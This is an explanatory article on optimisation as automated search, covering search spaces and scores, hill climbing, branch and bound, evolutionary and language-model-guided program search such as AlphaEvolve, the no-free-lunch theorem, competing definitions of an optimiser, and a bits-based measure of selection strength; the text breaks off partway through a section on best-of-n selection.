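# Optimisation as automated search, and why its results are hard to foresee

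## What an automated search consists of

Optimisation means finding, among the possible solutions to a problem, one that does best by some measure. Mathematicians, engineers and computer scientists have developed many methods for it, and they apply them to timetables, delivery routes, lenses, factories and the training of artificial neural networks. In most of these uses, a person specifies the possible solutions and how to grade them, and a computer program searches for one with a good grade. This is convenient, but nobody designed the resulting solution, so the person may have had no idea what it would be and may not understand it even after seeing it.

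Setting up an automated search requires specifying three things. The *search space* is the set of all candidates, which are the solutions the search may return. The *score*, or objective function, is a rule that gives each candidate a number, where higher is better. The *search procedure* is the method for choosing which candidates to try next and when to stop. The candidate that the search returns is the *winner*.

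Poole and Mackworth give a more formal definition in *Optimization*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence. An optimisation problem has a set of variables, each with a range of allowed values; a function that maps every complete assignment of values to a real number; and a criterion, usually to make that number as large or as small as possible. They mostly minimise the number and call it a cost. Multiplying a cost by −1 turns it into a score to maximise. Their definition doesn't include a search procedure, because many procedures can be applied to the same problem and may return different solutions.

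### A search with eight candidates

The simplest procedure tries everything. Mathematicians write its result as *argmax*. For a search space X and a score f,

argmax f = { x in X : f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in X }.

The related function *max* gives the highest number, and argmax gives whatever has that number. As a program it takes a few lines:

```
def argmax(candidates, score):
    best = None
    record = -infinity
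    for c in candidates:
        s = score(c)
        if s > record:
            best = c
            record = s
    return best
```

The first line takes in a list of candidates and a scoring rule. The next two lines store the best candidate so far, which starts empty, and its score, which starts at minus infinity so that the first candidate will beat it. The loop then scores each candidate in turn, and replaces the stored candidate and score only if the new score is higher. When the list runs out, the program returns the stored candidate.

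In this invented example, a baker makes three choices about a loaf, each with two options, and a panel of tasters marks all eight possible loaves out of 100.

| Loaf | Oven | Proving | Steam | Score | Held after this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cool | short | no | 41 | A (41) |
| B | cool | short | yes | 38 | A (41) |
| C | cool | long | no | 78 | C (78) |
| D | cool | long | yes | 62 | C (78) |
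| E | hot | short | no | 47 | C (78) |
| F | hot | short | yes | 79 | F (79) |
| G | hot | long | no | 58 | F (79) |
| H | hot | long | yes | 74 | F (79) |

The program returns F. If the panel gave loaf C one more point, C and F would tie at 79. Both would then belong to the argmax as mathematically defined, but the program would return only C, because it reaches F later and F's score equals the record without exceeding it. It would return F instead if the comparison used ≥ rather than >, or if the list ran from H back to A.

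With two more points instead of one, C wins outright. This small change to one of the eight scores produces a winner that differs from the old one in every setting, with a cool oven, long proving and no steam. Raising B from 38 to 77 is a much larger change but does not change the winner, and neither does doubling all eight scores, because the program uses only their order.

The baker's *intended aim* may be a loaf that sells or one that keeps for two days, but the program uses only the tasters' marks, and nothing in it refers to bread.

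### Writing a test instead of a solution

A baker who knew enough about dough could have written the recipe directly. The search required less knowledge, just a list of settings and some people to taste eight loaves. Programmers can likewise write a program that solves a problem, or they can write a test of how well a program solves it and let a search find the program. They often choose the test because it is much easier to write. Hand-written rules for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph never worked very well, but counting a program's mistakes on ten thousand labelled photographs takes a few lines of code.

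Checking an answer is also easier than finding one in some arithmetic problems. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding those two factors by dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions. For big enough numbers, only checking is practical. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave the example of RSA-2048, a product of two very large primes. Nobody had then managed to factor it, though anyone given the factors could quickly confirm them.

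As Poole and Mackworth point out, a program can check whether a solution, such as a timetable, breaks any rules by examining it alone, but must compare it with others to check whether it is optimal. When C gets its two extra points, for example, loaf F itself stays the same but its rank changes.

The main example is exam scheduling at the University of British Columbia. In one term, 30,000 students sat exams, and the university had to fit 1,700 course sections into 52 time slots and 274 rooms. If any section could go into any room at any time, each would have 14,248 possible places, and the number of possible timetables would have more than 7,000 digits. The rules fit on a page and are of two kinds. Hard constraints limit the search space to timetables in which no room exceeds its capacity and evening courses have evening exams. Soft constraints, including the number of students with back-to-back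 exams, make up the score.

Even so, the obvious version of the rules failed, because every possible timetable gives some student two exams at once. The constraints used instead allowed up to 30 clashes for each section and treated clashes as something to keep low. So the person who writes only the test still has real work to do, including finding out that the first test was wrong.

### The same parts in other settings

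Fitting a straight line to points on a graph has a well-defined search space and score. The candidates are all pairs of a slope a and an intercept b, and the usual score is minus the sum of the squared vertical gaps, −Σ(yᵢ − axᵢ − b)². This is a search only in a loose sense, because the best line can be calculated without trying any others. Setting the sum's derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations, and their solution is the best line.

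Planning a delivery round is closer to the ordinary meaning of "search". Ten stops can be visited in 3,628,800 orders, each scored as minus the distance driven, and a computer can try them all. With twenty stops there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the computer needs a cleverer procedure.

The pieces of a score interact, which makes the search harder than its size alone would. In a small scheduling problem from Poole and Mackworth, deliveries A, C and D can go at time 1 or 2 and delivery B at time 1, 2 or 3, and four costs depend on the combination of times chosen. Putting B at time 1 allows two of the four costs to drop to zero, but delivery C then adds 5 whichever time it takes. The schedule with the lowest total cost, 4, puts B at time 3, where those two costs cannot both be zero. Anyone who chose B's time first, by looking only at those two costs, would miss this schedule.

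The vocabulary of search applies only loosely to natural selection. There are rough equivalents of candidates (genomes), a score (how well a genome is copied) and a procedure (copying with errors, and unequal survival). *Optimization*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong last edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in May 2026, accordingly treats natural selection as an optimiser with an "implicit preference" for better replicators. But nobody defined the space of candidates, and no rule computes the score. A genome's success depends on the climate and the other organisms around it, and changes as they change. The process also never ends with a selected winner. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use evolution to explain their ideas about machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, but they warn in a footnote that they do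 not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

In neural network training, by contrast, the space and the score are both literal. The space contains every possible setting of the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Poole and Mackworth mention language models with more than 10¹² weights. The score is a formula written by a programmer, usually minus the error on a set of training examples. Training starts from one setting and adjusts it slightly many times, along a single path, so it is misleading to picture a program looking around in the space.

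The search also ends when training ends. A finished network that labels photographs evaluates a fixed function and tries no alternatives. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a forum post that condenses an earlier taxonomy, calls this *amortised* optimisation, in which a system evaluates a function it has already learned. In *direct* optimisation, the system works out an approximate argmax each time it runs.

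### Which systems count as optimisers

AI safety researchers have proposed several rules for distinguishing a system that searches, such as the training run, from one that does not, such as the finished photograph-labeller, but they have not agreed on one. They disagree partly because "optimiser" has more than one meaning. *Two senses of "optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) separates a system that solves a computational optimisation problem, such as a computer running a linear program solver, from a system that pushes its surroundings in some direction, as a person does. Researchers also disagree about whether to judge a system by its results, its inner workings, or its behaviour when disturbed.

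If optimisation is defined by its results, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity comes out much higher than it would if the system were missing or acted randomly. The standard objection, from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), uses an example that Filan credits to the AI researcher Abram Demski. Water stays in a bottle far more reliably with the cap on than with it off, so by this definition the cap optimises for keeping water in. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong because the cap is a rigid object, and the optimising happened when somebody designed it.

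A defender can exclude the cap on the ground that it is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser. Filan therefore adds the example of his liver, which is too complicated and hard to describe to be excluded this way. His liver is not optimising his bank balance, even though the balance is much higher than it would be without the liver, when he would be dead and earning nothing.

Years later Filan, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, found a case that fails in the opposite direction. He imagines himself playing Go and choosing his moves to win, while the great Go player Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if he falters or vanishes. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, so by that comparison he is not optimising for a win, though he obviously is. Both sets of cases undermine definitions that compare outcomes with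 and without the system, because the comparison depends on what else happens to be present, which has little to do with the system.

Hubinger and colleagues instead define an optimiser by its internal workings. It must search through possible outputs, plans or similar for ones that score high on an objective function, and it must explicitly represent that function. The bottle cap doesn't meet this definition, and neither, in general, do image classifiers, even though a training process has optimised them. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger argued that the mechanism matters because two trained models may behave identically on every training example even if one searches for ways to reach an objective and the other follows a collection of rules of thumb. The models can then behave differently in a new situation, and their past behaviour can't be used to predict this.

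The phrase "explicitly represented" is the weak spot. Filan put a puzzle to Hubinger about a badly written maze program. A variable named "my_utility" holds the length of the path, and another named "my_maximizer" holds, by mistake, a function that minimises. The program finds the shortest path, though its variable names suggest it looks for the longest. Hubinger replied that the real objective is the negative of the labelled one. That seems right, but it means that nobody can identify the objective from one component without understanding the whole mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that this makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one. Filan had hoped for a definition that someone could apply to source code without running it, but in a later review of his own post he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge,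 nobody had produced one.

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that the 2019 definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. A *selection* process can produce any candidate in the space, gets feedback on each one, and is judged only on its final output. Argmax is the pure case. A *control* process gets a single run, in which each choice takes effect immediately and changes which choices come later. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by its sensors and cannot repeat an approach to compare directions. A controller's performance is also harder to measure, because the alternatives to what it did never happened and have to be imagined.

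Demski does not claim a sharp border between selection and control. A gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts can try any of them at any time, which resembles selection. But the gambler cannot undo the losses along the way, so Demski classes this as control. He wants to avoid a definition that leaves out plants, which pursue complicated ends in a complicated environment with no apparent search and no written-down target.

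In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. The definition covers the whole system, so it doesn't require identifying a part that does the optimising. His opening example is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate midway, the program still arrives at the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or return nonsense after such a change.

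Flint says the basin in this example contains every number that the computer can store, but it is smaller than that. His code settles on minus the square root of two when started at −1, stops at once when started at 0 because the slope there is zero, and overshoots to about −3,900 and then diverges when started at 100. This error doesn't affect his definition, since he stresses elsewhere that every basin has a boundary, but it shows that someone has to find the boundary by checking.

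The bottle cap fails Flint's test because its target set is no smaller than its starting set, and because a water molecule placed outside the bottle does not tend to go back in. He declines to answer the question about the liver. The person, including the liver, and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and he compares asking which organ does the optimising to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

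Three ordinary systems show how much these views differ. Flint himself classifies the ball, and Demski classifies the thermostat and the chess program. The other classifications come from applying the definitions as written.

| | Thermostat, with heater and room | Ball rolling in a valley | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better results than in its absence (the view that Filan attacks) | Yes: without it the temperature drifts | Unclear: with no ball there is nothing to measure, though the valley itself would qualify | Yes, unless a stronger player would take over |
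| Hubinger and colleagues | No: it may store a target but it searches through nothing | No | Yes: it searches through moves and scores positions |
| Demski | Control | Neither: it has no sensors and no means of steering | Control over the whole game, with selection inside for each move |
| Flint | Yes: the room returns to a narrow band after a disturbance | Yes, weakly | Yes, against opponents it can beat |

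Everyone agrees that the chess program optimises, though on different grounds. The ball is an awkward case for Flint, who replies that optimisation comes in degrees, and that adding a robot to lift the ball over barriers lets the same system withstand many more kinds of disturbance. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on these definitions, calls such cases "boring" optimisation, because people usually reserve the word for something surprising or impressive. This describes usage fairly but gives no test. The LessWrong entry *Optimization* tests whether supposing a goal helps an observer predict what a system will bring about. It ranks the chess program Stockfish above the ball because the supposition helps only with Stockfish.

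No single definition is best for all of these cases, and the choice depends on the question. Flint's is suited to asking whether a process will resist interference, and Hubinger's to worries about what a trained model is searching for. Questions about which candidate a search will return, and how hard it selected, assume that there are candidates and scores. They therefore concern selection in Demski's sense, whether or not a mind, a robot or a valley is involved.

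### Two kinds of opacity

People call the results of a search opaque for two separate reasons. One is that nobody can predict which candidate will win (an *unforeseeable outcome*). The other is that nobody can explain how the winner works, even after the search has found it (an *opaque product*).

In lens design, a designer gives the program a rough lens, and the program adjusts it step by step until no small change improves it. *Predictability and unpredictability in optical system optimization* (2007) shows that the result can be hard to foresee when the adjusting algorithm is built purely for speed. In some regions of possible starting designs, two that are very similar end up as different lenses, and the borders between designs that lead to different lenses have a fractal-like shape. In those regions, the designer can do little but run the program to find out which lens it produces. The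 finished lens can still be explained, because its curves and spacings are known and the ordinary laws of refraction account for how it focuses light.

A network that labels photographs is opaque. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but doing so explains almost nothing. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Filan remarked that people could not yet say very much about how the insides of such networks work. The outcome of training one can still be predictable. An engineer who repeats a training run with the same data, random numbers and arithmetic will get the same weights, and so can know them exactly in advance without understanding them any better.

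## Choosing a procedure when not every candidate can be tried

Argmax always finds the best candidate because it tests all of them, but there are usually too many to test. Each yes-or-no choice added to a problem doubles the number of candidates. A computer that makes a million tests a second would take about 13 days to test the 2⁴⁰ combinations of 40 choices, and about 38 billion years to test the 2⁸⁰ combinations of 80 choices. Faster hardware barely helps, since a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more choices in the same time. Real problems can be far larger. *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2026) gives the example of an open-source database with 460 on-off options.

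In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky called any problem with a reliable test for solutions "trivial" in one sense, because a blind search through all the possibilities will eventually find a solution if there is one. In practice the search takes too long. Minsky estimated that a full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices in draughts and about 10¹²⁰ in chess. He thought that even a computer built from every particle in the galaxy would be too slow for chess.

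He added that being able to tell which of two candidates is better does not by itself shorten the search. There must also be some reason to expect that candidates related to a good one will be good too. Each shortcut below relies on a different kind of structure in the search space and fails where that structure is missing.

### Following the slope

A hill climber starts with one candidate and tests its neighbours, the candidates that differ from it in a single setting. If the best neighbour is an improvement, the climber moves there and repeats the process. It stops when no neighbour is better.

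Suppose the climber starts with loaf A of the baker's eight, which has a cool oven, short proving and no steam, and scores 41. Changing the oven gives E with 47, changing the proving gives C with 78, and adding steam gives B with 38, so the climber moves to C. C's other two neighbours, D and G, score 62 and 58, so it stops at C. It has tested six loaves and missed F, which scores 79. C is a *local optimum*, a candidate that beats all its neighbours without being the best overall.

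Running six tests instead of eight saves little, but the saving grows quickly with the number of settings. Forty yes-or-no settings give about a trillion candidates, but each candidate has only 40 neighbours, so a climb of 20 moves takes roughly 800 tests.

When the settings are numbers that can change smoothly, the program can use the slope of the score instead of testing neighbours one by one. When the aim is to reduce a cost, this is called *gradient descent*. Each step replaces the current value x with x − η × slope, where η is a chosen step size. Suppose the cost is (x − 3)², whose slope is 2(x − 3), and the search starts at x = 0 with η = 0.1. The slope there is −6, so x moves to 0.6. The next slope is −4.8, which takes x to 1.08. Every step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, and after 20 steps x is about 2.97. With a step size above 1, each step overshoots 3 and leaves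 x further from it than before.

Minsky thought the great virtue of this method was how slowly the work grows as settings are added. Estimating the slope takes about one extra test per setting, so doubling the number of settings only doubles the work of each step, whereas it squares the number of candidates in an exhaustive search. Neural network training is more efficient still, because a calculation that works backwards through the network gives the slope for every weight at once. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary evaluations, which makes it practical to adjust billions of weights together.

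Ganguly and Menzies describe the common remedies for local optima. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate, more readily at the start than later. Tabu search does not return to candidates it visited recently. Iterated local search makes a larger random change to the candidate it is stuck on and climbs again from there.

Minsky thought that flat stretches, which he called "mesas", were usually a bigger problem than false peaks. On hard problems, he wrote, most small changes make no difference to the score, and then one makes a huge difference. A combination lock is the extreme case. The lock stays shut whether three of the code's four digits are right or none are, so there is no slope to follow.

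### Ruling out whole regions

Another way to save tests is to prove that a large group of candidates cannot contain the winner. *Branch and bound* does this by building candidates piece by piece. Suppose a delivery round has 20 stops, and the program has already found a complete route of 100 km. It starts building another route, and the first five stops alone take 104 km. Later legs can't make the route shorter, so every route that begins this way is longer than 100 km. The program can discard all of these routes, about 1.3 trillion of them, without measuring any. It then goes back and tries a different fifth stop. Whenever it completes a shorter route, that route's length becomes the new limit, which lets it discard more candidates.

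The program can discard a beginning sooner if it has a better estimate of the remaining distance. If the first three stops take 60 km, and the shortest road into each of the other 17 stops is at least 2.5 km long, the whole route must exceed 102 km. The program can then discard that beginning too, with its 356 trillion completions.

Constraint solvers apply the same reasoning to hard rules. In the exam timetable at the University of British Columbia, a section with 300 students cannot go into a room with 200 seats, so the solver rules out that room for that section in all 52 time slots, wherever the other 1,699 sections go. If a section has only one possible room and time slot left, the solver assigns it there and removes that option from the other sections, which may leave some of them with only one option too.

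Unlike hill climbing, branch and bound guarantees that no candidate in the search space beats the one it returns, provided it runs to the end. If its estimates are weak, the program discards few candidates and may take as long as an exhaustive search.

### Varying past winners

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. In each round it scores them, favours the better ones as parents, and makes new candidates by randomly changing one parent (*mutation*) or combining settings from two (*crossover*). Good partial solutions can spread through the population and come together in one candidate.

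Crossover relies on good candidates having parts that are good separately, which is not true of the loaves. The two best, C and F, differ in all three settings, so crossing them can produce any of the other six loaves, all of which score below both parents. A cool oven works well with long proving and no steam, and a hot oven with short proving and steam.

*Differential evolution* combines candidates by arithmetic, so in its basic form it suits numerical settings. It takes three members of the population, a, b and c, and proposes a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed factor such as 0.8. With oven temperatures of 200, 230 and 210 degrees, the proposal is 200 + 0.8 × 20 = 216. The procedure usually copies some settings from an existing member into the proposal, and the result replaces that member only if it scores higher. Because the changes depend on the differences between members, they are large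 while the population is spread out and shrink as it converges, without anyone having to set a schedule.

### A language model as the source of variation

Random changes to a computer program nearly always break it, which makes programs an awkward search space for ordinary evolution. A language model that has learned from a great deal of code can propose changes that usually run. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that Google DeepMind built on this idea. The user provides a program that works, however crudely, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more numbers to maximise. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps:

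1. Pick a parent from a database of earlier programs, together with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions for improving the parent.
3. Have a language model write a set of edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement.
4. Apply the edits to the parent to make a new program.
5. Run the evaluator on the new program.
6. Store the program and its scores in the database.

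If the problem is to find the largest network of points and links with some property, the evaluator runs the program to build a network, checks that it has the property and returns its size. The evaluator can also test a new program on easy cases first and drop it if it does badly, so that the tests that need more computing time are kept for promising programs. The 2025 version used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to produce many suggestions, and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to produce occasional better ones. A run needs thousands of suggestions, compared with millions for FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of the same kind, so each test can take longer, up to about 100 hours of computing time per program.

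AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve searched over programs that look for multiplication methods by gradient descent, rather than over the methods themselves, and the winning program found the 48-multiplication method. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the changes to that program took 15 mutations and affected its optimiser, starting weights and loss function, among other parts. Novikov and colleagues report that, on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

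These results do not show how much the evolutionary loop contributed, because a strong language model might do nearly as well with a simpler procedure. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tests two such procedures. In one, the model writes many programs independently and the best one is selected. In the other, it writes them in batches and bases each new batch on some earlier programs that ran successfully. With equal budgets, at least one of these matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system in every setting tested. Redefining the search space improved the results of both simple and elaborate procedures.

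*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how widely this holds. It points out that these baselines do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative, in any domain, and reports that they do worse in the three domains it examines. But the method it proposes is also simple, and it finds that method competitive. Both papers are therefore evidence against the need for elaborate methods, though they disagree about which simple procedure is good enough.

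Open successors have also caught up on some tasks. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, though a comparison with published results cannot control for differences in computing budget.

Some of the gains in these systems come from tuning numerical constants. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems on 16 tasks. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only the constants, using 24 evaluations per program. The tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. They also found that about 30% of the lines of code added during a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, so part of the search budget went on ideas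 already discarded.

### Why no procedure is best for every problem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search procedure is best without some assumption about the problem. Their *no-free-lunch theorem* concerns procedures that never test the same candidate twice. All such procedures perform the same when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, with each assignment equally likely.

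With three candidates, a, b and c, each scoring 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores, few enough to check by hand. A fixed procedure tests a, then b, then c. An adaptive one starts with b, then tests a if b scored 1 or c if b scored 0, and finishes with the remaining candidate.

| Scores of a, b, c | Fixed procedure: scores in the order tested | Adaptive procedure: scores in the order tested |
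|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The procedures differ on particular rows. When only c scores 1, the adaptive procedure finds it on the second test and the fixed one on the third. When only a scores 1, the fixed procedure finds it on the first test and the adaptive one on the third. But the last two columns contain the same eight sequences in a different order, so any measure that depends only on the scores obtained has the same average for both procedures. For example, if limited to two tests, each procedure finds a 1 in six of the eight rows.

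Adapting to earlier scores doesn't help because they carry no information about untested candidates. Whatever the scores so far, exactly half of the assignments that fit them give any particular untested candidate a 1. For the same reason, a procedure that climbs hills would on average find the maximum no sooner than one that descends them, as Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter note in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016).

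The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible assignments of scores. Nearly all of those assignments are noise, which can't be described more briefly than by listing every score. The scores people care about come from physical things such as roads, lenses and ovens. For example, two delivery routes that differ only in the order of two neighbouring stops share most of their roads, so their lengths are similar, and a hill climber can use that similarity to find shorter routes.

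The theorem also holds under a weaker assumption than uniformity. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint showed that it holds exactly when any two assignments with the same number of candidates at each score are equally likely. In the small example, the three assignments with a single 1 must be equally likely, and so must the three with two 1s, but the two groups can have different probabilities. If a is more likely than c to have the only 1, the condition fails, and testing a before c is better.

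Everitt and colleagues assume only that simple problems are more likely than complicated ones. They use the *universal distribution*, which weights each assignment in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An assignment whose shortest program is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more likely. Under this distribution, some procedures do beat others once the search space is large enough. An assignment whose only 1 is at the first candidate has a very short program, while one whose only 1 is at an arbitrary position needs a longer program to specify that position. The two assignments have the same number of 1s but different probabilities, which violates Igel and Toussaint's condition.

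The advantage is limited, because a problem can be simple to describe and still hard to search. If one of a million candidates scores 1 and the rest score 0, about 20 bits are enough to specify the position of the 1. A search without that information needs about 500,000 tests on average, since each 0 rules out only one candidate. The universal distribution gives these needle-in-a-haystack problems enough weight that, for any procedure, the expected number of tests to find the maximum grows in proportion to the size of the search space.

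Everitt and colleagues stress that this bound is of little practical use. The constant of proportionality can be tiny, around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in one of their examples, so the bound rules out almost nothing on a search space of realistic size. It also concerns finding the exact maximum, while most people would settle for a candidate close to it. The argument does establish that a general preference for simplicity is not enough to make search easy. A procedure needs something more specific, such as a slope, a bound or parts that combine well.

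### How the procedure chooses among high scorers

A large search space usually contains many candidates with good scores, and the score alone does not determine which one the search returns. The recipe the baker gets from a hill climber also depends on where it starts. If it starts from loaf A, C, D or G, it ends at C, which scores 78 points, and if it starts from B, E, F or H, it ends at F, which scores 79.

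Small details of the procedure can also change the result. From D, a climber that compares all the neighbours before moving goes to C. One that accepts the first improvement it finds, and tries a different oven first, goes to H and then to F. Even argmax would return C instead of F if it had to stop after five tests.

Results from Pelleriti and colleagues also suggest that, in searches guided by language models, the program a run returns is one of many that the same prompt could have led to, some of them about as good. They picked 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best program and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The replays almost always produced a working program, but in the median case none of the ten matched the original exactly. An exact match is a strict test, because renaming one variable is enough to fail it. The replays still recovered a median of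 76% of the original's score.

The procedure also determines which candidates a search can return. In *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, Shu (2026) distinguishes the best candidate that a run visited, the best that it could have reached within its budget, and the best in the whole search space. Suppose a search starts at loaf A and has time to test only one neighbour, chosen at random. It can reach B, C or E, and the best of these is C, which scores 78. If it picks E, it returns a loaf that scores 47, which is 32 points below F, the best loaf overall. A luckier pick could have recovered 31 of those points. Recovering the last one would take another starting point, a larger budget or a different kind of move, because F is out of reach.

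Shu also ran 66,150 trials on artificial problems with 101 candidates each. Greedy local search reached the region around the true best in 20.7% of runs, while random sampling of the whole space reached it in 99.1%. These figures are weak evidence of how often real searches get stuck, because Shu chose the problems and the starting regions. Three quite different procedures confined to the starting region all had the same 20.7% success rate, so that rate mostly reflects how often the best region was within reach from the start. Random sampling also does well when a budget of 45 tests covers a large part of the space, but 45 tests would cover almost none of a space with 2⁴⁰ candidates.

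In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, the candidates that the search can reach depend on what the language model is likely to write, given the starting program and the prompt, so a candidate that the rules allow may still have almost no chance of appearing.

The budget can change which procedure is best, as well as how good a solution each one finds. Ganguly and Menzies compared 20 procedures on 106 software-engineering tasks, such as choosing settings for a compiler or a database. They gave each procedure a budget of 30, 50, 100 or 200 evaluations and repeated every combination 20 times. The experiment took about 14,000 hours of processor time.

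| Evaluations allowed | Overall winner | Median share of the gap between random search and the best achievable result that was closed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | EZR | 30.7% |
| 50 | EZR | 42.3% |
| 100 | Differential evolution | 52.0% |
| 200 | Differential evolution | 74.5% |

EZR picks its next test by measuring how close each untested setting is to the best settings tested so far and to the rest. This works well when the settings that matter fall into a few clusters, because a few dozen tests can then cover most of them. Differential evolution needs more tests before its population contains useful differences. The best procedure at 30 evaluations differed from the best at 200 on half of the tasks, and the best procedure changed at least once across the four budgets on 58% of tasks. Most head-to-head comparisons were ties, which suggests that the choice among many of these methods matters less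 than the number of published methods would imply.

One weakness of the comparison is that Menzies helped to develop EZR. Another is that the evaluations were predictions from a statistical model fitted to earlier measurements of software. Errors in that model could change how the procedures rank, because a distortion that flattens part of the space could hurt a procedure that follows slopes more than one that samples. Ganguly and Menzies argue instead that any error affects every procedure equally and so cannot change the ranking. The abstract also overstates one result by claiming that other methods match NSGA-II, a widely recommended procedure, with a twentieth of the evaluations. The detailed results show a fifth (200 for EZR against 1,000 for NSGA-II).

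### Searching afresh or using a learned shortcut

All the procedures so far are direct optimisation in Beren's sense, because they begin a new search for each new problem. Amortised optimisation does most of the computing once, in advance. Suppose a courier firm needs an hour of computing to plan each day's round. It could spend 2,000 hours solving old rounds, train a network to imitate the solutions, and then plan each new round in a second. After about 2,000 new rounds, the firm would have saved as much computing time as it used to solve the old ones, not counting the time to train the network.

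A direct search can use another hour to look for a better route, while the network, in its simplest form, gives the same answer however long it is given. If the city closes a bridge, the firm can update the distances, and the next direct search will account for the closure. The network may keep proposing routes over the bridge until someone retrains it. If the firm decides it wants quiet routes instead of short ones, it only has to give the direct search a new score, but the network contains no score that the firm can simply replace. Whether some trained networks carry out a search internally is a separate question.

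Many systems combine knowledge from earlier training with new tests on the current problem. In AlphaEvolve, the language model's weights stay fixed during a run, so its suggestions draw on what it learned in training, and the loop around it tests them on the current problem. This may help explain why such simple loops compete with elaborate ones. If the model's first suggestions are already good, a more elaborate procedure has less room to improve on the best of a few hundred.

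The work of choosing a procedure can also be done once and reused. Ganguly and Menzies condensed their 14,000-hour tournament into a small table that recommends an optimiser for a given budget and type of task. The table classifies tasks by whether they have one objective or several, and by whether their settings are mostly on-off, a small set of numbers or a large set of numbers. On tasks left out when they built the table, its recommendation equalled or beat the best choice made with hindsight 74.2% of the time. A more elaborate predictor, which needed 100 sample evaluations for each task, picked the right family of optimisers only 44.2% of the time. All the tasks came from one collection of software problems, so someone tuning a lens or a timetable could not rely on the table without running a new tournament.

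## Measuring how strongly a search has selected

Ganguly and Menzies graded search procedures by how far they improved the score. Another way to grade a search is to ask how often luck alone would have done as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of this in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires an ordering of the outcomes from worst to best and a *baseline distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were selecting for the score. The measure adds up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and turns that share into bits:

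selection strength = −log₂(share of the baseline at least as good as the outcome)

Each extra bit of selection strength halves the share. If the baker's eight loaves are equally likely, loaf C, the second best, has a share of 2/8 and a selection strength of 2 bits. Loaf F, the best, gets 3 bits, and loaf B, the worst, gets none. A one-in-a-million result gets log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. On average, it takes 2ᵇ random draws to match a result of b bits.

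The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, and it means the bits from independent choices can be added. If the baker also picks the second-best of eight jams, the combined share is 1/8 × 2/8 = 1/32, which is 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

### Three figures for the best of 1,000 draws

Suppose a search draws 1,000 candidates at random from the baseline and returns the best, with no ties. Researchers use this method, called *best-of-n*, with language models. The model writes n answers and a scoring rule picks one. There are three reasonable ways to measure how strongly this search selects, and they give different answers.

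The simplest is to count the draws. One candidate in 1,000 was kept, and log₂(1000) is about 10.0 bits.

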